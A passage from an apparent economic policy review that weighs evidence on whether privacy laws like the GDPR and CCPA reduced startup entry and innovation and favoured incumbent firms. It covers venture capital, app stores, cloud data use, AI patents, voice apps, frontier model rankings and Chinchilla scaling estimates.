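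In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people who share their data reduce the privacy of others. In the study by Aridor and colleagues, people who refuse to share also reduce the privacy of others. A data-rich firm may therefore lose less from a consent rule than one would expect from the number of refusals. But Aridor and colleagues studied a single intermediary, so they cannot tell whether large firms benefit more than small ones.

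### When a private firm sets the rule

Companies also set privacy rules. In September 2018, Apple released a version of its Safari browser that effectively blocked cookies used to follow people from one website to another, and Firefox introduced a similar block the next month. Peukert and colleagues saw a further drop in such cookies at about that time and suggest that the browsers may have caused it. In April 2021, Apple extended its restrictions to apps with App Tracking Transparency, which requires developers to ask iPhone users for permission before tracking them across other companies' apps and websites. Like California's opt-out, the rule mainly restricts data that passes between firms. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over how it had implemented the rule. The authority considered the implementation particularly harmful to small publishers. Italy's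 competition authority fined Apple a further €98 million that December.

None of these studies covers AI developers. The closest parallel is a business choosing an AI system to handle its customers' data. If such businesses behave like the websites did in May 2018, they will favour well-known suppliers, at least while the rules are new or enforcement seems likely. But switching may be harder for a company that has built its software around one AI model than for a website, which can remove an advertising tool in minutes. The studies have even less bearing on training data, because a developer that scrapes the web does not need a website owner to choose it as a supplier.

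## Did privacy law reduce startup entry and investment?

The tools on websites show which existing vendors gained or lost customers, but not how many companies investors declined to fund or founders never started. Economists have looked for those effects in venture capital, app stores, cloud computing and sales of new products, and commentators often present the results together. Silicon Continent, a blog by a former member of the European Parliament, lists falls in venture deals and new apps as signs of both less innovation and fewer entrants, alongside Google's gains in web technology.

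Less innovation in Europe, fewer new firms and more concentrated markets are separate outcomes. Innovation can fall without any loss of firms if existing companies drop their boldest projects. The number of small firms can also change sharply with little effect on concentration as measured by the HHI, which gives small firms hardly any weight. Only the entry of new firms and market concentration bear directly on whether privacy law protects incumbents.

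### Venture capital

Many young technology companies depend on venture capital funds, which buy stakes in them and often provide advice and contacts. Over the past decade, venture investment averaged 0.2% of GDP a year in the EU and 0.7% in the United States, according to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

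Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, compared monthly deals in EU and US companies from January 2014 to April 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to US deals, according to the journal's publisher, INFORMS (2021). A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results. The relative fall was about 31% for companies that rely heavily on data, 30% for companies up to three years old and 34% for early-stage deals.

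The timing also suggests that the law caused the decline. Deals in companies that sell to consumers, which are more exposed to the GDPR, had already declined after the EU adopted it in 2016. Deals in companies that sell to other businesses declined only once it began to apply. The effects were largest in the first six months, and some lasted through the next six.

Martin and von Grafenstein note that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so these figures do not mean that European investment shrank by a quarter. The studies suggest that it would have grown faster without the privacy law.

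The comparison can also exaggerate Europe's loss if investors move money from Europe to America. Suppose each has 100 deals a month, and the GDPR leads investors to switch ten of them from Europe to America. Europe now has 90 deals and America 110, so Europe has lost 10% of its deals but is 18% behind America. The total number of deals is unchanged. Developers sell AI models worldwide, so fewer European entrants would not necessarily mean fewer competitors.

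Another possible cause is the American AI boom, which began at about the same time as the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein raise this possibility only about the cloud computing study, but the boom could have affected venture deals just as much. The similar result for the rest of the world makes a purely American cause less likely, though other countries may have had AI booms too.

A follow-up paper looks at whose money withdrew. In its June 2025 version, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, separated American from European investors, using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019:

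| EU deals, relative to American ones | Number of deals | Amount invested |
|---|---|---|
| Led by American investors | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| Completed by EU investors | −13.0% (not significant) | −4.5% (not significant) |

The estimates for EU investors are too imprecise to show whether their investment fell or stayed the same. NBER estimates the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year.

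American funds also became more likely to join European deals as junior partners to European funds, and the probability that a European deal included both American and EU investors rose by about 37%. The average distance between a start-up and its lead investor fell by 14%. Jia and colleagues argue that the GDPR made it harder to judge whether a start-up complied and what compliance would cost, and that this gave local investors an advantage. The American withdrawal eased over time, which is consistent with investors learning how the law worked.

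Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper, with a partly different set of authors and a new method called triple differences. It adds a comparison between industries that depend more and less on data. Suppose the number of funding rounds changes as follows:

| | Before the GDPR | After the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, data-heavy industries | 100 | 90 |
| Europe, other industries | 100 | 100 |
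| United States, data-heavy industries | 100 | 115 |
| United States, other industries | 100 | 105 |

In this example, data-heavy industries in Europe lost 10 funding rounds relative to other industries, while those in the United States gained 10. The estimated effect of the law is the difference, a loss of 20 rounds, half of which comes from the American gain. The method removes anything that affects all European industries equally, such as a weak economy, but it doesn't remove the effect of an AI boom that mainly helps data-heavy American companies.

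Using this method, Jin and colleagues found a relative decline of 19.2% in funding rounds with American investors but no EU ones, in the European industries most exposed to the law. This figure covers a different group of deals from the earlier 21%, so it is not simply an update. It also does not show how many start-ups raised money from European investors instead.

Jin and Wagman co-wrote the 2021 article and both versions of the later paper, so the three are not independent. The journal provides replication files for the 2021 article, so other researchers can check its results. The June 2025 version of the later paper discloses that Wagman and Jia received support from an organisation called Data Catalyst. Martin and von Grafenstein call the declines large and say they would be worrying "if confirmed".

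### Why a million apps disappeared

App stores make it possible to count new products directly. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number available peaked at 2.8 million in late 2017, then fell by almost a million by the end of 2018. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, compared with 600,000 in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47%.

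The third of apps that disappeared had a combined market share of only about 3.3%. If their users had spread across the remaining apps in proportion to each app's size, the market would have become only slightly more concentrated, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) rising by about 7%, for example from 1,000 to 1,070.

The apps that were never launched could matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues conclude that developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a law that discourages launches also prevents future hits. In their model, the fall in entry eventually reduces users' benefit from apps by about 32%.

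These estimates have no control group. Janßen and colleagues looked for one by comparing developers in the EU with developers in six other countries, including India, Japan and Russia. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% in the other countries. They take the similar rates as a sign that the law affected developers worldwide, but the rates would also be similar if the apps disappeared for reasons unrelated to Europe.

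Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, argue that Google itself removed most of the apps that disappeared, in its first big clean-up of the store since it opened in 2008. Google was removing outdated apps and apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy, and its software had become better at detecting copies of popular apps. The decline began in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR applied, when 116,654 apps disappeared in a single day. About half a million more followed by the end of April. Janßen and colleagues had dismissed Google's privacy measures as a cause because they came well before or well after May 2018, but Kollnig and Binns object that this overlooks the clean-up.

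Apple's App Store had no comparable drop. It had long removed apps whose developers stopped paying an annual fee, so it had no such backlog. Kollnig and Binns also note that Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue. A developer could have kept an app on sale elsewhere, so would have had little reason to withdraw it worldwide because of a European law.

Several of the patterns that Janßen and colleagues cite could be due to either the GDPR or Google's removal of apps without privacy policies. Among apps that asked for access to sensitive information, 30% disappeared within a quarter, compared with 16% of the rest. The apps that disappeared had also received few updates. Their developers may have decided that compliance was not worth the cost, or Google may have been removing abandoned apps.

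The clean-up theory has gaps too. Kollnig and Binns have no record of what Google removed. They date one part of the clean-up to 2018 because the number of apps fell then, which assumes what they are trying to show. They also rely on a technical standard that Google announced in December 2017, but according to the headline of a report they cite, it was a rule for new and updated apps. That would not explain why old apps disappeared.

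Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because entry also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google doesn't control. But in both stores, entry began falling before the GDPR applied. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as Janßen and colleagues argue, or the app market may have been maturing. Without a control group, the data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

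Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. So the GDPR probably did remove some apps, but the survey can't show how many, and it missed developers who had left the business. Martin and von Grafenstein think the critique casts serious doubt on the headline result, and the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps should not count as established.

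### Less data in the cloud

Existing firms may also have responded to the GDPR by using less data. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using records from a large cloud computing provider. In a version revised in February 2026, they compared about 16,000 European firms with a similar number of American ones, excluding any that used data centres on both sides of the Atlantic. They allowed for trends that differed by industry and level of cloud use.

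| Gap between European and American firms | First year of the GDPR | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Data stored | −12.9% | −25.7% |
| Computing used | −7.8% | −15.4% |

The estimates are differences in logarithms, so the exact gaps in the second year are slightly smaller, at about 23% and 14%.

The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR, but the American AI boom could still have caused the gap between them. Demirer and colleagues checked whether the gap came from firms moving to other cloud providers or their own servers, from different prices, or from websites' cookie notices, and found that none of these explained it. These checks would not detect the effect of an AI boom.

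An AI boom doesn't fit the results perfectly either. The gap was wider in storage than in computing, and it was widest among manufacturers. Because AI needs a lot of computing, a boom would probably have widened the gap most in computing and among software firms. In the second year, manufacturers stored 40% less data and used 32% less computing than their American counterparts. Software firms stored 25% less data and used 15% less computing.

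Martin and von Grafenstein also find the result for manufacturers hard to reconcile with the GDPR, since manufacturers are unlikely to use more personal data than software or service companies. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the result may seem surprising, but point out that manufacturers also hold data on staff and customers. They suggest that manufacturers may find it easier than software or service firms to do without data.

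Comparing European countries with each other would avoid the problem of the American boom. Demirer and colleagues compared countries that firms considered strict on data protection with more lenient ones. Data storage fell by 6.3 percentage points more in the stricter countries, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Even if the GDPR caused the whole gap, it may have cost most firms little. Demirer and colleagues estimate that it raised the cost of using data by 22%. Because data is a small part of what firms spend, production costs rose by only 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, which would support the argument that compliance favours them. But these estimates depend on how firms' balance between storing data and computing with it changed. Martin and von Grafenstein reject that method,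 because the GDPR regulates computing with personal data as well as storing it.

The study can't show whether the GDPR affected entry, because the firms in it were already using the provider's services well before the law took effect. It also leaves out multinationals, so it can't show whether the law helped the largest companies.

Demirer and colleagues also collected 1,730 published GDPR fines. A quarter were below €2,000, and small businesses paid them. So regulators do pursue small firms, but many of the fines are tiny compared with the €20 million maximum that might worry an investor.

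### New products and patents

Blind, Niebel and Rammer measured innovation more directly, using surveys of German firms. Their study found that the GDPR had no effect on total innovation up to 2020 but changed its type, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. Sales of products that were new to the firm but already existed elsewhere rose by 1.8%, while sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%. The shift came mainly from smaller and younger firms, firms that sell to other businesses, and service and knowledge-intensive industries.

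Blind, Niebel and Rammer suggest that having to reorganise their data helped firms find ways to improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms may have changed products just to comply with the law, then reported the new versions as innovations. Companies that said the GDPR was holding back innovation also reported higher sales of these revised products, so they may not have considered those products very valuable.

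Frey and Presidente (2024) found a similar change of direction in patents. The total number of new patents stayed the same, but companies researched and patented more privacy technology.

The GDPR also increased entry in one industry by creating a market for software that tracks personal data and manages consent. Several of these start-ups have reached valuations above $1 billion. Europe gained little from this, since most of the leading firms are American, and Martin and von Grafenstein describe European companies as marginal. They cite research that attributes this to Europe's fragmented market, limited demand and weak venture capital sector.

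Surveys of German businesses are more negative. In a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35% said the GDPR had complicated innovation and fewer than 5% said it had helped. The digital industry association Bitkom has asked companies each year whether the law made them abandon innovation projects or not attempt them. The proportion saying yes was 14% in 2019 and has been between 56% and 100% since 2020. These answers suggest that the burden is widespread, but they don't show how valuable the lost projects were. Companies may also blame the law for projects they dropped because the idea was poor.

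Much of the evidence from medicine is anecdotal. One Scandinavian research group said it had spent more time on GDPR compliance than on research. Martin and von Grafenstein reject a study that blamed the GDPR for clinical trials moving out of Europe, partly because the study did not account for the Covid pandemic. A study in Finland found that a national law on reusing health data reduced research with medical registries, but that the GDPR did not.

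### The overall effect on innovation

Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, and their working title was "Much Ado about Little?". They concluded instead that the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, though they doubt the headline results on apps and cloud computing. They rely mainly on the surveys, the venture capital studies, the shift towards less original products and a small fall in European AI patents.

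Most of this evidence points in the same direction, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests. The venture capital results come from one group of researchers. The surveys and the product study cover Germany, where von Grafenstein considers businesses unusually cautious about legal risk, so their results may overstate the effect elsewhere in Europe. Most of the measured effects are small, but the estimates generally stop at about 2021, and the effects could have grown since.

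There is little sign of the GDPR benefits that might have helped new firms. Martin and von Grafenstein know of only one study that tested whether the law increased trust in companies that collect data, and it found no increase. People also rarely use their right to move their data to another service.

The evidence for fewer new firms is therefore weaker than the evidence for less innovation. The venture capital studies suggest that the law reduced the number of European start-ups that received funding, but they do not estimate how many were never founded because of it. The studies of investment, cloud use and products do not measure market concentration. The main evidence on that still comes from web technology, where the overall increase in concentration was temporary.

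Another study suggests how incumbents could benefit. After the GDPR, a large telecoms company asked its existing customers again for permission to use their data. The proportion who agreed to at least some collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% let the company share their data with other companies. A well-known firm can therefore keep collecting data from its own customers, while a newcomer that needs data from other firms gets very little. Martin and von Grafenstein warn that rules restricting access to other firms' data favour incumbents.

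They disagree about what to do. Martin, a political scientist, wants legislators to relax the rules on collecting, using and sharing data. He suggests rethinking purpose limitation and data minimisation, and in some cases letting companies use data unless people opt out. He argues that simplifying paperwork without making data easier to use would probably achieve neither aim.

Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, thinks the main problem is uncertainty about what the law already allows. For example, the GDPR presumes that reusing data for research is compatible with the purpose for which a firm collected it, and this can apply to private companies too. He would focus on clearer guidance and more efficient procedures. He also wants to bring the separate EU rules on cookies into the more flexible GDPR, with compulsory certification to prevent abuse.

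The venture capital results give some support to von Grafenstein's view. American investors turned to local partners and their withdrawal eased over time, which suggests they were worried about an unfamiliar law. The telecoms study fits Martin's view better, because clearer guidance would not persuade the other 96.5% of customers to share their data.

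## What do studies of AI firms show?

Only a few economists have studied AI firms specifically. In the most direct test, *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data*, Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet (2022) study companies that offered voice apps when California introduced its privacy law, the CCPA. They argue that limits on trading data most harm firms that need a lot of data but have few customers to collect it from. Other researchers have counted AI patents or asked companies whether the GDPR gets in the way of using AI.

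### Who pays when data becomes harder to trade

In Canayaz and colleagues' model, firms make products with labour and data. They can buy data from other firms or collect it from their own customers, which is easier with a large customer base. Some firms depend on data more than others.

A privacy law adds friction to the data trade, so some of the data a firm pays for never becomes usable. If the seller receives a price *p* per unit and a fraction *τ* is lost, the buyer pays *p* / (1 − *τ*) for each usable unit. Suppose data costs €1 a unit before the law, and that afterwards a fifth is lost and the seller's price falls to €0.95. The seller then receives 5 cents less per unit sold, while the buyer pays about €1.19 per usable unit, 19 cents more than before.

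The buyer bears most of the cost because it has few customers and cannot easily collect the data itself, so it has to keep buying. Firms with many customers can collect data cheaply and adjust how much they sell, so the price they receive does not fall much.

In the simulations, every type of firm loses profit because less data reaches the firms that would use it best. Data-dependent firms with few customers lose the most. According to Canayaz and colleagues, these are the firms that could otherwise have grown to compete with the incumbents.

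If the law instead makes it harder for firms to collect data from their own customers, large and small data-dependent firms lose a similar proportion of their profits, partly because the small ones can still buy data. In this model, a strict privacy law therefore favours large firms only to the extent that it restricts trade in data more than its collection.

This matters for applying the results to Europe. Martin and von Grafenstein expect the GDPR to have stronger effects than the CCPA because its rules on access to data are stricter. But the GDPR restricts the collection of data as well as its trade. In the model, limits on collection would make data-dependent firms poorer without widening the gap between large and small ones much.

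### Voice apps after the CCPA

To test the model, Canayaz and colleagues gathered data on every app listed in the American store for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. People use these apps for tasks such as ordering food, playing games or checking their bank balance. Between January 2017 and February 2022, the researchers recorded 27,614 apps from 15,642 firms, along with customers' ratings and reviews.

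The main results rely on the published accounts of listed companies, so they exclude most of these firms. The final sample contains 1,586 listed companies, most of which had no Alexa app and served as a comparison group. Canayaz and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare changes in return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of the value of what a company owns.

After California introduced the law in 2018, the return on assets of companies with voice apps fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to others in the same industries. The fall was 2.9 points for companies whose apps had no ratings. Both falls are large compared with the sample's median return of 5.6%. In a separate comparison among companies with voice apps, those with highly rated apps gained 4.5 points relative to those with low-rated apps.

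Canayaz and colleagues treat a high rating as a sign that a company has many customers, and so plenty of in-house data. But a rating measures how much customers like an app. The number of reviews would be a better guide to how much data the company has. When the researchers included both measures, only the rating mattered. Companies with better products may simply have done better, regardless of how much data they held.

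The comparison also depends on very few companies. The average rating across all 1,586 companies is 0.02 out of 5, because the researchers counted those without a rated app as zero. The lowest rating a customer can give is 1, so fewer than 40 companies can have had a rated app. If those apps had typical ratings, between 3 and 4, the number was closer to ten.

Allowing for companies' debt, size and age reduces the estimated loss for those without ratings from 2.9 points to 1.7, which is still statistically significant. When the researchers measured customer bases by reviews alone, however, the same adjustment reduced the loss from 2.1 points to 1.0, which could have been due to chance.

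The timing is another problem, because the decline was clearest after the CCPA took effect in January 2020, just before the Covid pandemic. Even within an industry such as retail, firms with voice apps may have fared differently in the pandemic from firms without them.

It is also unclear how much the CCPA reduced the supply of data. Canayaz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 1% to 5% of consumers opted out of data sales, which would barely reduce the supply. But many firms stopped selling data before the law took effect, which could have reduced it much more. The estimates do not measure the law's total effect because the comparison group was also subject to it.

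Finally, "AI firm" is a loose description of these companies. A bank that lets customers check their balance through Alexa is using Amazon's technology, so its profits are weak evidence about the prospects of a company that develops AI models.

### Which results survived the revision

An earlier version, *Privacy Laws and Value of Personal Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2021), made stronger claims. It reported that the CCPA helped companies that already had plenty of data, defined as those with more reviews per app than the median before the law.

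| | December 2021 version | August 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa apps | 19,334 from 11,436 firms | 27,614 from 15,642 firms |
| Listed companies matched to an app | 209 | 381, before exclusions |
| Main comparison | Companies with many reviews per app and companies with few | Companies with voice apps and others in their industries |
| Outcomes | Ratings, reviews, valuation, margins, sales, investment, earnings forecasts | Return on assets |
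| Data-rich firms in the model | Can gain at other firms' expense | Lose, but less than data-poor firms |

In the 2021 version, the stock market value of data-rich companies rose by 18% relative to the others, after allowing for the size of their assets. Their operating margins rose by 4.7 percentage points and they invested more. Their apps' ratings improved by 0.5 points out of 5 among listed companies, but by only 0.06 points among all firms.

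Data-rich firms also gained about 280 more reviews per app than the others, which Canayaz and colleagues interpret as a growing advantage in data. But popular apps tend to attract more reviews with or without a privacy law. The median app had two reviews, so it would have had to grow extremely fast to keep up.

The two versions also use different models. In the earlier one, data-rich and data-poor firms compete for the same customers, so when the law forces data-poor firms to produce less, data-rich firms can sell more. Data-rich firms gain overall only if this effect outweighs their lost income from data sales. In the simulation, their profits rise by less than 1%.

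The later version no longer reports the gains in valuation, margins, investment and ratings. It still finds that companies with weak customer bases did worse than those with strong ones. It is less clear whether the strong ones gained outright. The 2022 estimates imply that a company whose apps had an average rating above about 2.6 did better than its industry peers, but Canayaz and colleagues conclude only that such companies suffered less.

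Martin and von Grafenstein still repeat the earlier claims in their 2026 review. Neither version tests whether data-rich companies increased their market share or whether fewer firms entered the market. The evidence is therefore consistent with limits on the data trade favouring incumbents, but does not establish that they do.

### AI patents and established firms

Patent data cover many more companies and countries. *Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024) tests whether the GDPR pushed inventors towards methods that need less data, using AI patent applications from 57 countries and 76 industries between 2010 and 2021.

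They sorted the patents by method. Deep learning, in which a model learns from a very large number of examples, counts as data-intensive. Four other approaches count as data-saving:

- rules-based systems, whose logic people write by hand
- Bayesian methods, which combine data with prior assumptions
- transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another
- synthetic data, which replaces real examples with artificial ones

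Patent applicants with more business in the EU shifted towards data-saving methods after the GDPR, and companies based in the EU accounted for most of the change. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the shift was small, with data-saving patents rising by 1.6% and data-intensive ones falling by 1.5%. They also report that EU companies' AI patents fell by 1.1% overall. American companies kept a wide lead even in data-saving methods.

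Frey and colleagues conclude that the GDPR appears to have reinforced the dominance of established companies. Theirs is the only patent study here that addresses who gained. Their finding is consistent with the arguments about fixed costs and in-house data.

There are reasons for caution, though. AI innovation was already becoming more concentrated among established firms during the 2010s, so the researchers had to separate the law's effect from an existing trend. A large share of patents also doesn't imply a large share of customers. An established company may patent more because its legal department files applications routinely, while a start-up spends its money on building a product.

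The classification would also be hard to apply to today's chatbots. A typical developer trains a model on an enormous amount of text, adapts it to particular tasks and adds synthetic data. This combines deep learning with two methods that Frey and colleagues class as data-saving.

### Why national totals cannot show who gained

*Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world* (Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau, 2025) reports a larger estimate. It covers 559,962 US AI patents by inventors and organisations in 48 countries from 2000 to 2019. EU countries produced about 10% fewer patents a year than if they had kept pace with countries that had weaker privacy laws. The researchers left out countries such as Japan and Switzerland, whose laws are similarly strict.

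Yoon and colleagues date the effect from 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU authority, set out its approach to reforming the old rules. That was five years before the EU adopted the GDPR and seven years before it applied. Inventors may have begun to adjust early, but much else changed after 2011, including the European debt crisis and the rapid spread of deep learning. They found similar results when they started from 2016 or 2018, so the choice of year is less of a worry, but it is still difficult to separate the effect of the law from that of an AI boom centred outside Europe.

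They also compared countries by culture, using scores based partly on surveys of IBM employees from around 1970. The gap in patents was wider in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty. It was about 3% wider for every ten points of discomfort on a 100-point scale, and there was no clear gap in countries with low scores. This would support von Grafenstein's view that uncertainty about the law causes much of the harm.

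Some of the cultural results are less credible as reported. Yoon and colleagues state that the law reduced AI patents by about 103% in the countries that score lowest on "indulgence", a measure of how freely people pursue enjoyment. A fall of more than 100% is impossible. The paper treats a difference in logarithms as a percentage, and the correct figure would be about 64%. The same error has little effect on the main result, which is reported as 10.8% instead of 10.2%.

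Even a perfect national estimate could not show whether incumbents gained, because it would not separate their patents from those of other firms. Suppose a country's largest AI company files 60 patents a year and its small firms file 40, and the total falls from 100 to 90 after a privacy law. The largest company's share rises from 60% to 67% if the small firms account for the whole loss, but falls to 56% if the largest company does.

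Yoon and colleagues obtained consistent results when they counted AI companies instead of patents. The company count is closer to a measure of entry, and it suggests that fewer AI companies operated in the EU than otherwise would have. Like the patent count, it does not measure concentration.

Not every study finds that Europe lost ground. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) analysed 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no absolute fall in EU patents after the GDPR, the Green Deal or the AI Act. They also found that the EU did better than the United States in AI.

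These findings conflict less than they seem to because, as with venture investment, EU patents could keep growing and still fall behind where they would have been without the law, which is what Yoon and colleagues estimate. Companies also often apply first in their home market, so counting American patents may overstate American companies' output relative to that of European companies, and counting European applications may do the reverse. Tomić and Dragičević used AI patents mainly to examine the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in 2021, and data privacy patents to examine the GDPR. In data privacy, the EU's total fell relative to other countries, but its number of high-quality patents rose.

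### What companies report

In 2020, James Bessen and co-authors published *GDPR and the Importance of Data to AI Startups*, a survey which, as Canayaz and colleagues summarise it, found that AI start-ups were diverting limited resources to deal with the GDPR. That is what one would expect if compliance has high fixed costs. But because the survey covered only start-ups, it cannot show whether larger companies found the law any easier to handle.

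German businesses increasingly describe the GDPR as an obstacle to using AI. In Bitkom's surveys, the share saying so rose from 34% in 2022/23 to 52% in 2024, according to Martin and von Grafenstein. About half of those companies said the GDPR made it harder to train models with enough data, though 44% also said it gave them legal certainty. Among firms in the information economy, ZEW found that 24% said in 2024 that the GDPR had hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020.

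The increase may reflect wider use of AI rather than a more restrictive law. Many more companies tried AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a company that has never tried it has no reason to complain that data protection gets in the way. Most respondents are probably customers of AI developers, not developers themselves, and the figures do not cover which suppliers they chose. The figures therefore cannot show whether caution about the law helped established developers.

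By contrast, Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found that major American financial companies with a larger share of the European market, and so more exposure to the GDPR, invested more in AI and introduced more AI innovations that raised revenue. Their study looked at the companies five years after the law took effect. They argue that the GDPR forced companies to organise their data properly, which they also needed to do to use AI well, and that many would otherwise have put off such an expensive and disruptive project.

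The sample had only 11 companies. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that these are among the richest and most technically capable firms in the world, and that weaker American rules may have made it easier for them to use AI once their data was in order. A bank with a large European business may also differ from its rivals in other ways that affect how much it spends on AI.

If the finding holds more widely, the GDPR could encourage AI use overall while helping established companies more than new ones. A large bank with decades of disorganised records has a lot to gain from being forced to sort them out, while a start-up has few old records and could build its systems properly from the beginning.

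### How much carries over to frontier developers

*Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says economic research consistently finds that the GDPR's largely fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms and independent AI developers. There is a reasonable case that this is true of small firms in general, but these studies don't establish it for AI developers because none of them compares the compliance costs of large and small developers.

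Most of the data also predates ChatGPT. Yoon and colleagues' patent data ends in 2019, while Frey and colleagues' patent data and the company accounts in the CCPA study end in 2021. The German surveys run to 2024 but mainly concern the use of AI. In their February 2026 review, Martin and von Grafenstein discuss no study of companies that develop generative AI. These sources therefore provide no direct evidence on whether privacy law has made the market for frontier models more concentrated.

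Patents are a particularly poor guide to that market. A patent application must describe the invention publicly, and developers often prefer to keep their training methods secret. Much of what makes a leading model better than a mediocre one, such as the choice of training data or the amount of computing power, may never appear in a patent. A developer could therefore move far ahead of its competitors without any change in its share of patents.

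The argument about traded data is weaker when developers can use public data instead. In the model of Canayaz and colleagues, firms that need a lot of data but have few users to supply it should suffer most. OpenAI was such a firm in its early years, but it could use text from the public web, which the CCPA largely exempts, so it depended much less on buying data from companies with many customers. The model fits better where no public substitute exists, as with private messages, medical records or conversations with a rival's chatbot.

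## How much does proprietary user data matter at the frontier of AI?

The argument that privacy law entrenches incumbents assumes that the data a company collects from its own users helps decide who builds the best products. The history of chatbots doesn't fit this assumption well. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine or a social network, yet in November 2026 their newest models roughly tied for first place on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Meta, which has one of the world's largest collections of user data, came late to language models and had to catch up.

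*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an earlier ranking, from November 2024, in which people compared two models' answers and chose the better one. OpenAI led with 1,340 points, followed by Google DeepMind with 1,303, xAI with 1,290 and Anthropic with 1,286. Meta's best model had 1,267. Meta's data had not put it in the lead, though it was not far behind. By the ranking's formula, people would have preferred OpenAI's answer to Meta's about 60% of the time.

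xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. It is not a clean case of success without user data, though, because xAI had close ties to Musk's social network, X.

A company can therefore reach the frontier with little first-party data, and having a lot of it doesn't guarantee a lead. This doesn't show that the data is worthless, since Meta might have done worse without it or might have been unable to use much of it. The platforms' money and data centres also mattered to the newcomers. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, was an early investor in Anthropic.

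### What more text adds

Researchers have measured how much a language model improves with more training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word or part of a word. Lower is better.
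- *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training set, because language is partly unpredictable.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model.
- *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.
- *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants that the researchers estimated from the data.

Because *D* is in the denominator, each extra token helps less than the one before. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69, *A* at 406.4, *B* at 410.7, *α* at 0.34 and *β* at 0.28. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments in *Chinchilla Scaling* and got noticeably different values, including 2,085 for *B* and 0.366 for *β*. Both sets of estimates can be applied to Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their findings. It had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. Doubling the text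 while keeping the model the same size would have had this effect:

| | 2022 estimates | 2024 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss before doubling | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| Part of the loss due to limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| The same part after doubling | 0.134 | 0.058 |
| Loss after doubling | 1.908 | 1.957 |
| Fall in loss | 1.5% | 0.9% |

On the 2022 estimates, doubling the training text reduces the model's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens to choosing among 6.7. A small fall in loss can still make a model noticeably more useful. Nothing can remove the part of the loss called *E*, but doubling the text cuts the rest by 11 or 12%.

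But few firms could double a training set of that size with their own users' data. A platform that added 10% would reduce the loss by only 0.1 to 0.2%. These returns look even smaller than the 6% fall in errors per doubling that Jones and Tonetti calculated for image recognition, although loss and errors are not directly comparable.

The formula describes pre-training with the methods of 2022, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also treats all text from a given mix of sources as equally useful. A million medical conversations might hardly change a model's average loss on general text but greatly improve its answers to patients. The formula is therefore good evidence that a platform does not win by sheer volume of data, but weak evidence about the value of data on subjects that the public web covers poorly.

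Developers have also found ways to make their own training material. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), the first version of the paper above, lists simulated environments, models that practise against themselves, and synthetic data. It warns that synthetic data can make a model less accurate, and that producing it takes computing power, which makes computing power a bigger barrier to entry.

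Reinforcement learning has also made user data less important for some tasks. The model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to a good result. In mathematics and programming, software can often check the result automatically, so the developer needs problems and tests but hardly any personal data. The method is harder to apply when software cannot easily check the result, such as whether a reply comforted a grieving person or a draft matched what a manager had in mind. In those cases, the user's reaction is often the best evidence available.

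### How a product learns from its users

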